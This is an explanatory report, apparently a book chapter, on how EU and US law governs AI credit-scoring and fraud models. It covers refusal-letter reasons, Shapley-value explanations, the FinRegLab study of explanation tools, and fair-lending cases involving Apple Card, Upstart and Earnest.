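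A customer whose bank blocks a payment because of a fraud score gets no explanation under Article 86, because the system is not high-risk.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. According to its preamble, the technical standards and other guidance for complying with the Act were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise it, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too much. This is a good reason to give makers more time, but a less convincing one for banks, which can train reviewers and consider whom a model might harm without a technical standard.

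Many systems will remain exempt for longer, because the Act will apply to a private bank's high-risk system that was in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council apply this rule to the whole type and model, not each copy. A vendor that supplies a scoring model to its first bank in November 2027 can therefore sell the same design to other banks in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Lenders often retrain their models on recent data, and borrowers could benefit sooner if this counts as a significant change in design.

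The postponement does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation formally began on 2 August 2026. The right is probably of little use yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that define them. The exemption for existing systems also seems to cover every credit-scoring system now in use.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

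A bank cannot easily check whether its model treats ethnic minorities worse if it does not know its customers' ethnicity. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use this data to detect and correct bias, but did not extend that permission to the banks that used the systems or to systems outside the high-risk category.

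The new Article 4a extends the permission to both, and it already applies. A bank may now use data on ethnic origin to test a fraud model or an AML monitoring system, which matters because most of the Act's other protections do not cover these systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and there must be a risk of unlawful discrimination or of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

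It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, so a bank that rents a fraud model can run the test itself but cannot send data on its customers' ethnic origins to the vendor to investigate.

For fraud models, the article only gives permission, and the European Parliament and Council state expressly that it does not oblige anyone to test for bias. A bank that suspects its fraud model discriminates may prefer not to check. Banks have less excuse for not testing for age or sex bias, because they usually know their customers' age and sex, and the GDPR does not list either as sensitive data.

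### The fraud monitoring that payments law requires

The payments specialist Berryman (2026) explains in *The monitoring you have to prove* that EU payments law has required payment firms since September 2019 to monitor transactions for fraud. They must consider stolen login details, the payment amount, known fraud scenarios and signs of malware, among other things. The law does not require them to use AI, but a bank that handles millions of payments a day can hardly do this by hand.

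The planned Payment Services Regulation would make the duty stricter. The customer's bank would have to monitor a payment before carrying it out, and the recipient's bank before making the money available. Berryman points out that the customer's bank would have to refund the payment if it could not show the customer that both banks had monitored it, unless the customer had acted fraudulently. Banks would therefore need a record for each payment, not just a general description of the fraud system. It is unclear how the customer's bank would prove that the recipient's bank had monitored the payment.

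Banks would also have to refund consumers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The customer would have to report the fraud to the bank and the police, and the bank would have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal. It could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence.

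These refunds would help victims but would also give banks a reason to stop more legitimate payments. Suppose holding a €2,000 transfer costs a bank €10 in staff time and annoyed customers. If the bank must refund any fraud, it saves money by holding every such transfer with more than a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. Of 200 transfers at exactly that level of risk, 199 are legitimate. The AI Act does little to offset this incentive, because the model used to select transfers to hold is exempt from the high-risk duties.

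The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Observador's *Comissão do PE aprova reembolso por burlas e levantamento de dinheiro* (2026) reports that a European Parliament committee approved the rules on 1 December. Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably towards the end of 2028.

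## Giving reasons for a refusal under US credit law

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Europe's rules on explaining credit decisions are more recent, and some have yet to take effect. The US duty applies whether a loan officer, a simple scorecard or a black-box model made the decision. It is narrower than the EU standard, because the lender must name the main factors that counted against the applicant but need not explain how it used them. Identifying those factors can still be hard when a model has hundreds of inputs, because the lender must work out which mattered most.

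### What the letter must contain

Under the Act, a lender owes reasons for any adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, making the terms of one customer's account worse and refusing a request for a higher credit limit. The lender has 30 days to respond to a complete application. Its letter must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, she then has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

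Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must say "age of automobile", even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why the car's age counted against her.

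This duty still applies when an employee is involved in the decision, whereas human involvement can remove the duties under Article 22 of the GDPR. If software scores an application and an employee then assesses it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the application goes to an employee because its score is borderline, and the employee refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the letter must name that fact.

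The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on court rulings and a Senate report to explain why lenders must give reasons for a refusal. Lenders who know they will have to give reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who learn the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit.

### The separate notice about a credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second duty when a lender relies even partly on a report from a credit agency. Under the U.S. Code, the lender must disclose the credit score it used, name the agency, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. The notice must list the "key factors" that lowered the score. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* limits these to four, in order of their effect on the score, but the notice must also include the number of recent credit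 enquiries if that was a key factor.

These factors explain only the credit score, and a lender may refuse an applicant for other reasons. Suppose a lender refuses a woman with a good credit score because her rent takes up 60% of her income. The key factors might include her card balances, because those kept her score from being higher. If she saw only those factors, she might spend months paying off her cards and then be refused again because of her rent. Under the commentary to Regulation B, listing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal.

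If a lender uses information from somebody other than a credit agency, such as an employer, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the nature of that information only if the applicant asks in writing within 60 days.

### Suspected fraud and closed accounts

Regulation B has no general exception for suspected fraud, so a bank that refuses a credit card application because of a fraud score must give the applicant specific reasons. "Suspected fraud" would probably be too vague, because the refusal letter must name the factors that the system scored. The bank can still keep some details of its methods secret. If a recently issued phone number raised the score, the letter could list "telephone number" without revealing that the system treats newer numbers as riskier.

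The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* says that refusing a credit card payment in a shop is not an adverse action if the circumstances suggest fraud, for example because someone has used the card unusually often in a short time. The bank therefore does not have to give reasons unless the refusal also ends the account or worsens its terms.

A bank that closes a credit card account usually has to give reasons, unless the customer is behind on payments or has stopped using the card. It usually does not have to when it closes an ordinary bank account, because Regulation B defines credit as a right to defer payment of a debt, and a customer spending her own money is not deferring payment. The people whose deposit accounts Wells Fargo froze could not have used this law to demand reasons.

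The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to anyone, not just lenders, who takes adverse action based on a consumer report. A bank that closes an account because of an outside agency's report may therefore have to name the agency, which lets the customer check the report for errors. If the bank relied only on its own monitoring of the customer's payments, it generally doesn't have to tell her anything under either law.

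### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB concluded that the law does not allow lenders to use complex models if they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In a note to the circular, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models."

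Regulation B comes with sample letters that contain a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason on the list when that reason is inaccurate or too vague. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, the lender should not write "insufficient projected income", even if it believes that people in that profession will earn less.

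The second circular also covered cuts to existing credit. It cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. A lender that did this today would probably have to name the type of business, because "purchasing history" would not tell the customer which purchases led to the cut.

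After the change of administration, the CFPB withdrew both circulars and 65 other guidance documents on 12 May 2025, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The agency said it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open reissuing some of the documents.

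The withdrawal had limited legal effect because the circulars created no duties of their own, and their main conclusions follow from rules that the CFPB left in place. A lender still cannot accurately describe the factors that its model scored against an applicant if it cannot identify them. In the notice, the CFPB criticises one of the 67 documents, an opinion about fees for account information, for going beyond the statute, but it does not criticise the two circulars on that ground. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has explained how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in consumer cases.

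Lenders have lost a clear official answer on hard cases, such as the one about professions. Applicants have probably lost more, because the CFPB also said it would do only the enforcement that the statutes require. State authorities and other federal regulators can still act, but a refused applicant can rarely find out that the reason in her letter is wrong.

### Which factors are the principal reasons?

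Even a scorecard that anyone can read does not settle which reasons to give. Suppose a lender scores applicants on three factors: how much of their available credit they use, how long they have had credit, and how many lenders have recently made enquiries about them. More points are better, and an applicant needs 100 to pass. One applicant gets 75:

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average applicant | Below maximum | Below average |
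|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 15 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Length of history | 20 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Recent enquiries | 40 | 45 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 155 | 117 | 80 | 42 |

The main reason for her refusal is credit use if the lender measures from the maximum, but the length of her history if it measures from the average. The lender could list all three factors, but if there were thirty and room for only four, the choice of measure would determine which reasons the applicant saw.

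Comparing her scores with the average better explains why this lender refused her and accepted others. Most applicants lose many points on credit use and pass anyway, while few have such a short history. If she had scored the average for length of history, she would have had exactly 100 points and passed. If she had instead scored the average for credit use, she would have had 90 and still been refused.

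The maximum is more useful if she wants to know what to do next. She can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, but she could pay down her cards, and 25 more points for credit use would be enough. Congress wanted the letter both to explain the refusal and to help the applicant, but the reason that best explains a refusal is not always the most helpful one.

The commentary to Regulation B describes two acceptable methods. A lender may compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, as in the table, or with the average for only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either method. A lender that measured from the maximum instead would have to show that its results met this test.

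Even the two approved methods can rank the reasons differently. If applicants who only just pass average 30 points for credit use, 33 for length of history and 39 for enquiries, our applicant is 15 points below them on credit use and 13 below on length of history, so credit use comes first again. The lender could lawfully give either method's top factor as the leading reason.

### Shapley values

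A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so the lender only has to choose a baseline to compare them with. In a more complex model, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, a short credit history might matter only for people who have also applied for several loans recently. Shapley values are one way to divide the result among the inputs. They come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to work out how much each player contributed to what the group earned.

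Start with the average score of all applicants. Replace one input at a time with the applicant's own value and record how far the average score moves at each step, until all the inputs are hers. The order can affect how much each input seems to contribute, so the method averages over every possible order. For input $j$ in a model with a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

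Here $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the average score when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do among all applicants. The square bracket is the change in the average score when $j$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $j$. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.

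With nothing filled in on the scorecard, the score is the average, 117. Filling in the applicant's credit use replaces the average of 30 points with her 15, which lowers the score to 102. If her length of history is filled in first, adding her credit use lowers the score from 92 to 77. The change is −15 in every order because the scorecard adds up the points, so the Shapley value for credit use is −15. By the same reasoning, the values are −25 for length of history and −2 for enquiries. These are the differences from the average in the table, and they add up to −42, the difference between her total and the average total.

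This result holds for any additive model with independent inputs. Independence matters because some versions of the method use the known inputs to estimate the missing ones. If people with short histories also tend to have more enquiries, filling in a short history lowers the expected points for enquiries too, so the method attributes part of one factor's effect to the other.

Shapley values divide the blame for a low score fairly enough, but when a model is not additive, they do not show what would change the result. Suppose one model deducts 30 points if an applicant has both a short history and many enquiries, and another deducts 30 points if she has either or both. Compared with someone who has neither problem, an applicant with both gets a Shapley value of −15 for each factor under either model. Fixing one problem would recover all 30 points under the first model but none under the second.

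*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) applies a version of the method to refusals by lenders that predict each applicant's probability of default. It works with any type of model and compares the applicant with a baseline other than the average. The lender has to choose that baseline, as it does with a scorecard. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), which compares refused applicants with ones who passed, warns that amounts can add up exactly even if the lender chose an unsuitable comparison.

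The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs form eight possible groups, but 652, the number in one set of US credit data, form more than a computer could ever work through. Lenders therefore use software that estimates the values, and different programs do so in different ways.

### Testing the explanation tools

The most direct evidence on whether such software works comes from *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit research group, and two Stanford professors. The study examined tools from seven technology companies and free ones, including LIME and SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. It applied the tools to the same lending models, so differences between the explanations came from the tools.

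The researchers built their models from the credit records of a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017. The two simplest models used 44 inputs, and two complex ones used all 652. Four of the companies added their own models. The researchers then tested each tool's fidelity, meaning how reliably it identified inputs related to the model's decisions. In one test, they checked whether other applicants who resembled a refused applicant on the inputs the tool identified were also likely to be refused. In another, they improved those inputs and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They compared this drop with the effect of improving randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the identified ones.

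Some tools did well on these tests, even with complex models, but others did no better than the correlated inputs, or even the random ones. If a lender used one of the worst tools, the reasons in its letters would be no better than reasons picked at random. The weak tools did poorly with simple models too, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex ones.

The study has some important gaps. The company that supplied the data hid the names of many inputs, so the researchers could not test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into reason codes that a customer can understand. They also had no correct answers to check the tools against, so they could show that a tool beat random choice, but not that it had found the most important factors. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender cannot use the study to avoid the tools that failed. JPMorgan Chase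 and a Mastercard charity helped to pay for the project, though the study's criticism of some tools suggests that the funding did not make the findings especially favorable to the industry.

### When explanations disagree

Blattner and Spiess found that tools sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong and sometimes because several answers are reasonable. Tools with high fidelity largely agreed with each other about the same model, while those with low fidelity were more likely to give inconsistent answers.

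Even the good tools' results differed more for complex models, mostly because those models contain many similar inputs. A simple model might have one input for late mortgage payments, while a complex one has separate inputs for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. One tool may select the 30-day input and another the 90-day input. When the researchers grouped related inputs, most of these differences disappeared. Which of the three inputs a tool selected would matter little to a borrower given "late mortgage payments" as the reason.

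Grouping inputs can also hide differences that matter to the applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a group of inputs about revolving credit, such as cards. A high value for the group does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the share of the limit in use. An applicant who owes $900 on a card with a $1,000 limit is using 90% of her credit, but her debt is small. If her refusal letter gave "high card balances" as the reason, it would be wrong, and it might discourage her from asking for a higher limit, which could help her more than reducing the balance.

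The same paper shows that the correct figure for a group of inputs can differ from the sum of their individual Shapley values, so a lender that runs standard software and adds up the results may rank the reasons in the wrong order. Grouping makes the tools' results agree more often, but the law requires reasons to be specific as well as accurate.

### Are reasons worked out afterwards good enough?

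The case for post hoc reasons starts with how little the law requires. The lender must name the principal factors in a refusal but need not describe the model, and the regulation has never required a single method for choosing those factors. If two approved methods can give different leading reasons for the same scorecard, it makes little sense to reject Shapley values because another method might have given a different answer. In an additive model with independent inputs, Shapley values match one of the approved methods exactly.

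Supporters can also argue that borrowers gain from better predictions. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the best complex model in the FinRegLab study ranked the defaulter as riskier about 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the better of the two simple models. A more accurate model should refuse fewer people who would have repaid, and some of them may care more about getting the loan than about getting a perfect letter explaining a refusal. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the complex model also had almost fifteen times as many inputs.

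Critics share Rudin's objection to explanations that are only usually right, because each refusal letter has to be true for the person who receives it. If a tool gets the main factor wrong in 5% of cases, a lender that refuses 100,000 people gives 5,000 of them a false reason. Under the commentary, lenders may choose between reasonable methods of ranking the factors, but they may not name a factor that the model did not use.

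A lender that can choose the explanation tool, the comparison group and the way inputs are grouped may also settle on the combination that produces the least embarrassing letters, and applicants would probably not notice. An interpretable model would show the factors and their effects, but the lender would still have to choose the comparison, as the scorecard shows.

The critics are right about unchecked tools, and the study gives good reason not to trust a tool merely because a vendor sells it for this purpose. But some of the tools found factors that made a difference to the model's predictions, so the results do not support rejecting every post hoc explanation. A lender can run similar tests on its own model before it sends any letters, and keep the results to show a regulator or a court. It should also fix its comparison group in advance and check that each reason code matches the input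 behind it. A lender that cannot show that its reasons are accurate gets no exemption under Regulation B for having chosen a model that is hard to explain.

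## Testing lending and fraud models for discrimination: Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest

An applicant can't tell from the reasons for one refusal, however accurate, whether the lender turns down women or Black applicants more often than other people. That requires comparing thousands of decisions, as New York's financial regulator did for the Apple Card and independent monitors did for the online lending platform Upstart. Massachusetts accused another lender, Earnest, of never checking for such differences. At the time of these cases, federal regulators treated unequal results as possible discrimination even if nobody intended them. Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, has ruled out this interpretation since July 2026.

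### Two kinds of discrimination

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. A lender that entered applicants' race into its model would be doing this. Using a close proxy, an input that predicts repayment solely or largely because it correlates with race, is usually considered disparate treatment too. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

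Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of the law firm's four reports as Upstart's monitor, sets out the usual test for disparate impact:

1. Does the model cause disproportionate harm to a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting default?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or policy that serves the same need with a smaller gap between groups?

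A large gap between groups is not illegal in itself. In court, the lender can justify it by proving a business need, unless the borrower proves that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

For the first step, investigators often use the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, so the ratio is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70. As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators consider a ratio below 0.80 worrying, and the Upstart monitors used a stricter threshold of 0.90. The lender would have to approve 480 Black applicants to reach 0.80 and 540 to reach 0.90. Investigators also check whether the gap could be due to chance. With only 50 applicants in each group, the gap between 60% and 42% would narrowly miss the usual threshold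 for statistical significance, but with 1,000 in each group it is clearly significant.

The ratio does not show why the gap exists. Black applicants in the example might have lower incomes or more debt, so an investigator can use regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in those respects. If the gap then disappears, the lender probably treats similar applicants alike. But a regression that holds credit scores constant cannot show whether using the scores causes an avoidable gap. The Upstart monitors therefore measured the gap without adjusting for any of these factors.

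### Why fraud models need a different test

Most applicants pass a bank's fraud checks, so approval rates can look similar even if the model makes far more errors for one group than another. Suppose 10,000 people under 50 and 10,000 older people apply for an account, and 100 in each group are fraudsters. The model catches 50 fraudsters in each group. It also flags 2% of the honest younger applicants (198 people) and 6% of the honest older ones (594 people).

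The bank accepts 97.5% of the younger group and 93.6% of the older group. The adverse impact ratio is 0.96, which passes either threshold, yet an honest older applicant is three times as likely to be refused as an honest younger one. A better test compares the false positive rates, which are 2% for the younger group and 6% for the older group.

This test also allows for real differences in fraud. If thieves prefer to steal older people's identities, more of the applications in older people's names will be fraudulent, and a lower approval rate for that group will partly reflect fraud that the bank caught. The false positive rate excludes those fraudulent applications because it is the share of honest applicants whom the bank refused.

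The customer is often the victim of payment fraud, so a model can also fail a group by missing fraud against it. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) therefore measures both how well a model protects each group from fraud and how well the bank serves that group's honest customers. In one of its two artificial sets of payments, men and women had similar true fraud rates, with a gap of 0.024 on the paper's scale. In the other, the rates differed by 0.101. A bank that compared only how many payments it blocked for each sex could mistake a difference in fraud rates for bias, or miss bias that the difference hid.

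Banks rarely publish data that outsiders could use to run these tests. Partly for this purpose, Jesus and colleagues released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, six sets of a million artificial account applications each. To protect the real applicants, the researchers added random noise to a bank's records and grouped ages and incomes into bands before training a program to generate similar records. They also built known biases into variants of the data, so developers can check whether a correction works when they know the cause of the problem.

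The original bank had screened out very few applicants, so the researchers knew the outcome for almost everyone. A bank that refuses the people it flags would have to investigate a random sample of them, or approve some, to measure its false positives.

Models trained on these datasets tend to wrongly flag honest applicants aged 50 and over more often than younger ones. The datasets include age, income and employment status but not sex or ethnic origin, so they cannot be used to test for bias on those grounds. Developers have tried corrections on the real data from which the datasets were derived. *FairGBM* limits the gaps between groups during training, and *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023) adjusts the training data beforehand. Banks will be wary of any correction that weakens detection. Jesus and colleagues say that a loss of a few percentage points often means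 millions in extra fraud.

### Apple Card: similar treatment, poor explanations

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Customer service could not explain the difference to the entrepreneur, who suspected that a black-box algorithm discriminated against women. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits within days.

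The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The regulator ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers and concluded that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics got similar results. The bank could give ordinary reasons, such as income, debts or missed payments, for its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. Couples who shared their money often had different credit histories, for instance because only one had signed the mortgage.

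The regulator's findings are good evidence that the bank did not hold women to a stricter standard than equally creditworthy men. They are weaker evidence about whether the bank could have narrowed any remaining gap, because the regulator did not publish approval rates or credit limits by sex and did not describe a search for a less discriminatory alternative. The regulator did acknowledge that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, payday lenders often report unpaid loans to credit agencies but not repaid ones, so their customers cannot improve their scores by repaying.

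The regulator criticised the bank's explanations, although federal law does not require a lender to give reasons when it approves a card with a disappointing limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal against their limit, until the bank dropped the wait after the complaints. The bank's staff could explain the decisions when the regulator asked, so the customers' confusion came from poor service, not from an unexplainable model.

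In June 2020, Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as reducing their debts, and approves them if they complete it. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had joined and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card.

### Upstart: how much accuracy should a lender give up?

Upstart provides lenders with a machine learning model that uses unusual data, including where borrowers went to college. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the finding but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax test its model.

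The monitors found no strong evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex, although they could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally. The gaps in interest rates were too small to require further investigation under their method. But Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, so the monitors began looking for a less discriminatory alternative. They left out different combinations of inputs and changed the model's settings, then measured each version's accuracy and the gaps between groups.

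Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two candidates:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of the lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every tested group |

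The error points reflect how well the model predicts default and early repayment, both of which cost investors money. Upstart would gain directly from either alternative because it earns a fee on each loan, but it could lose business if investors were unhappy with their returns.

The monitors preferred Model 2. They calculated that if they tested Upstart's own model on new samples of similar borrowers, its average error would be within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. Upstart accepts that uncertainty when it launches a model, they argued, so an alternative within the same 10 points should serve its business about as well. They also tested another alternative, which was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. The monitors were cautious about this result because data from the later loans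 had helped them choose the inputs.

Upstart objected that the monitors should compare the two models directly. Suppose, for example, that a lender's model has errors of 980, 1,000 and 1,020 points on three samples of borrowers, and an alternative has errors of 985, 1,005 and 1,025. The alternative does worse on every sample, but its average error of 1,005 is well within the first model's range, which is wide only because some samples are harder for both models.

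Upstart was right on this point. The range in the monitors' method also shrinks as testing becomes more thorough. It was 10 points either way with five samples, but would have been about 5 with 15. A lender using that method could therefore rule out more of the fairer models simply by testing more.

Even so, a consistent difference can still be too small to matter. Model 2 predicted default about as well as Upstart's model, so there was little reason to fear that it would lead more people to take out loans they could not repay. Its main cost was the 3.6% fall in expected profit, which the monitors calculated by assuming that Upstart's existing predictions were correct. They doubted this assumption because their tests suggested that Upstart's model overestimated defaults.

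The test in the official commentary on Regulation B was then whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less disparate means. That wording does not specify how much lost profit is acceptable, and the monitors knew of no court ruling on a comparable case.

Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it had updated its own model before the monitors finished. It accepted nearly all their other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not their standard for accuracy, and the project ended in March 2024 without agreement. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that refuses any loss of accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, because its developers built the original to maximise accuracy.

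Upstart proposed its own method instead and said it could substantially narrow approval gaps, but the monitors did not verify this. The company planned to use the method when an approval ratio fell below 0.80, or when the model overestimated a group's risk of default.

### Earnest: a college's record, a fixed rule and wrong reasons

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement with the state Attorney General's Office. The settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains the state's allegations, which Earnest denies.

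Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate of people who had attended the applicant's college. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who had never missed a payment could get a worse score because other people from the same college had defaulted. The college's default rate might still have helped to predict whether an applicant would default, but the settlement does not give figures for how much it helped or how large the gap between groups was.

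The model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights Earnest's employees had chosen. It was therefore much easier to follow than Upstart's model, which would have made a suspicious input easier to find, but the state says Earnest never tested the scorecard for disparate impact.

Until June 2023, Earnest also used a fixed rule to automatically refuse applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders), without considering whether they could repay. The state alleged that this risked discrimination by national origin.

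Some of Earnest's refusal letters gave the wrong reason because employees chose from a menu of reason codes that lacked some of the factors the models used, including the college default rate. If the real reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons, but the software sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to see how the model had reached that result.

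Human decisions at Earnest were also inconsistent. The company's written policy required senior approval for exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters could override them in practice. They could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and Earnest had no standard way of recording such decisions. According to the state, some applicants with similar finances got different results. Earnest later designed a model at least partly to reproduce the underwriters' decisions.

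Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models and fixed rules for discrimination every year. It may no longer use the college default rate or the green card rule. It must also have methods to ensure that its models are interpretable and that every refusal letter gives accurate reasons.

### Is a simpler model fairer?

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared simple and complex models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. Like FinRegLab's study, it measures accuracy by AUC, which is how often a model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a borrower who repaid. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

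| Model or correction | AUC | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, an interpretable model | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Reweighing the training data | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The ratio compares approvals for a disadvantaged group, which Alcarva defined by ethnic and socio-economic background, with approvals for other applicants. The models did not use sensitive characteristics as inputs, but other inputs evidently carried some of the same information. Even among creditworthy applicants, the interpretable model's approval rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group.

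Reweighing makes some past borrowers count for more than others when the model learns. In the standard version, a borrower in group $g$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

Each borrower's weight is the share of borrowers who would have the same combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Suppose 720 of 800 majority borrowers repaid, and 160 of 200 minority borrowers did. Overall, 88% repaid, so if repayment were unrelated to group, 176 minority borrowers would have repaid. Each of the 160 who did gets a weight of 176 ÷ 160 = 1.1, and each of the 40 who defaulted gets 24 ÷ 40 = 0.6. For the majority, the weights are about 0.98 and 1.2. After weighting, both groups have a repayment rate of 88%, and the model is less likely to treat inputs associated with the minority as signs of risk. But if the original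 difference in repayment continues among future borrowers, the model will underestimate the minority group's risk.

Adversarial debiasing uses a second model to find group differences in the first model's results, then adjusts the first model to reduce them. The version in the table was more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression and closer to equal approvals. The corrections also changed the ratio far more than the choice between a simple and a complex model did. The data come from a single lender, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere, but the results are good evidence that interpretability does not make a model fair.

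When lenders do not record borrowers' race, US regulators have estimated it from their surnames and addresses to test for discrimination. This method inevitably misclassifies some people.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced that statement, effective 21 July 2026, with one that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the agency will no longer use such claims under the Act.

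Disparate treatment remains illegal, so a lender may not use race in a model or deliberately use a substitute for it. The new rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, sex or national origin to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, as Leung (2026) explains in a guide for compliance staff. Lenders had used these programmes to offer disadvantaged groups credit on better terms.

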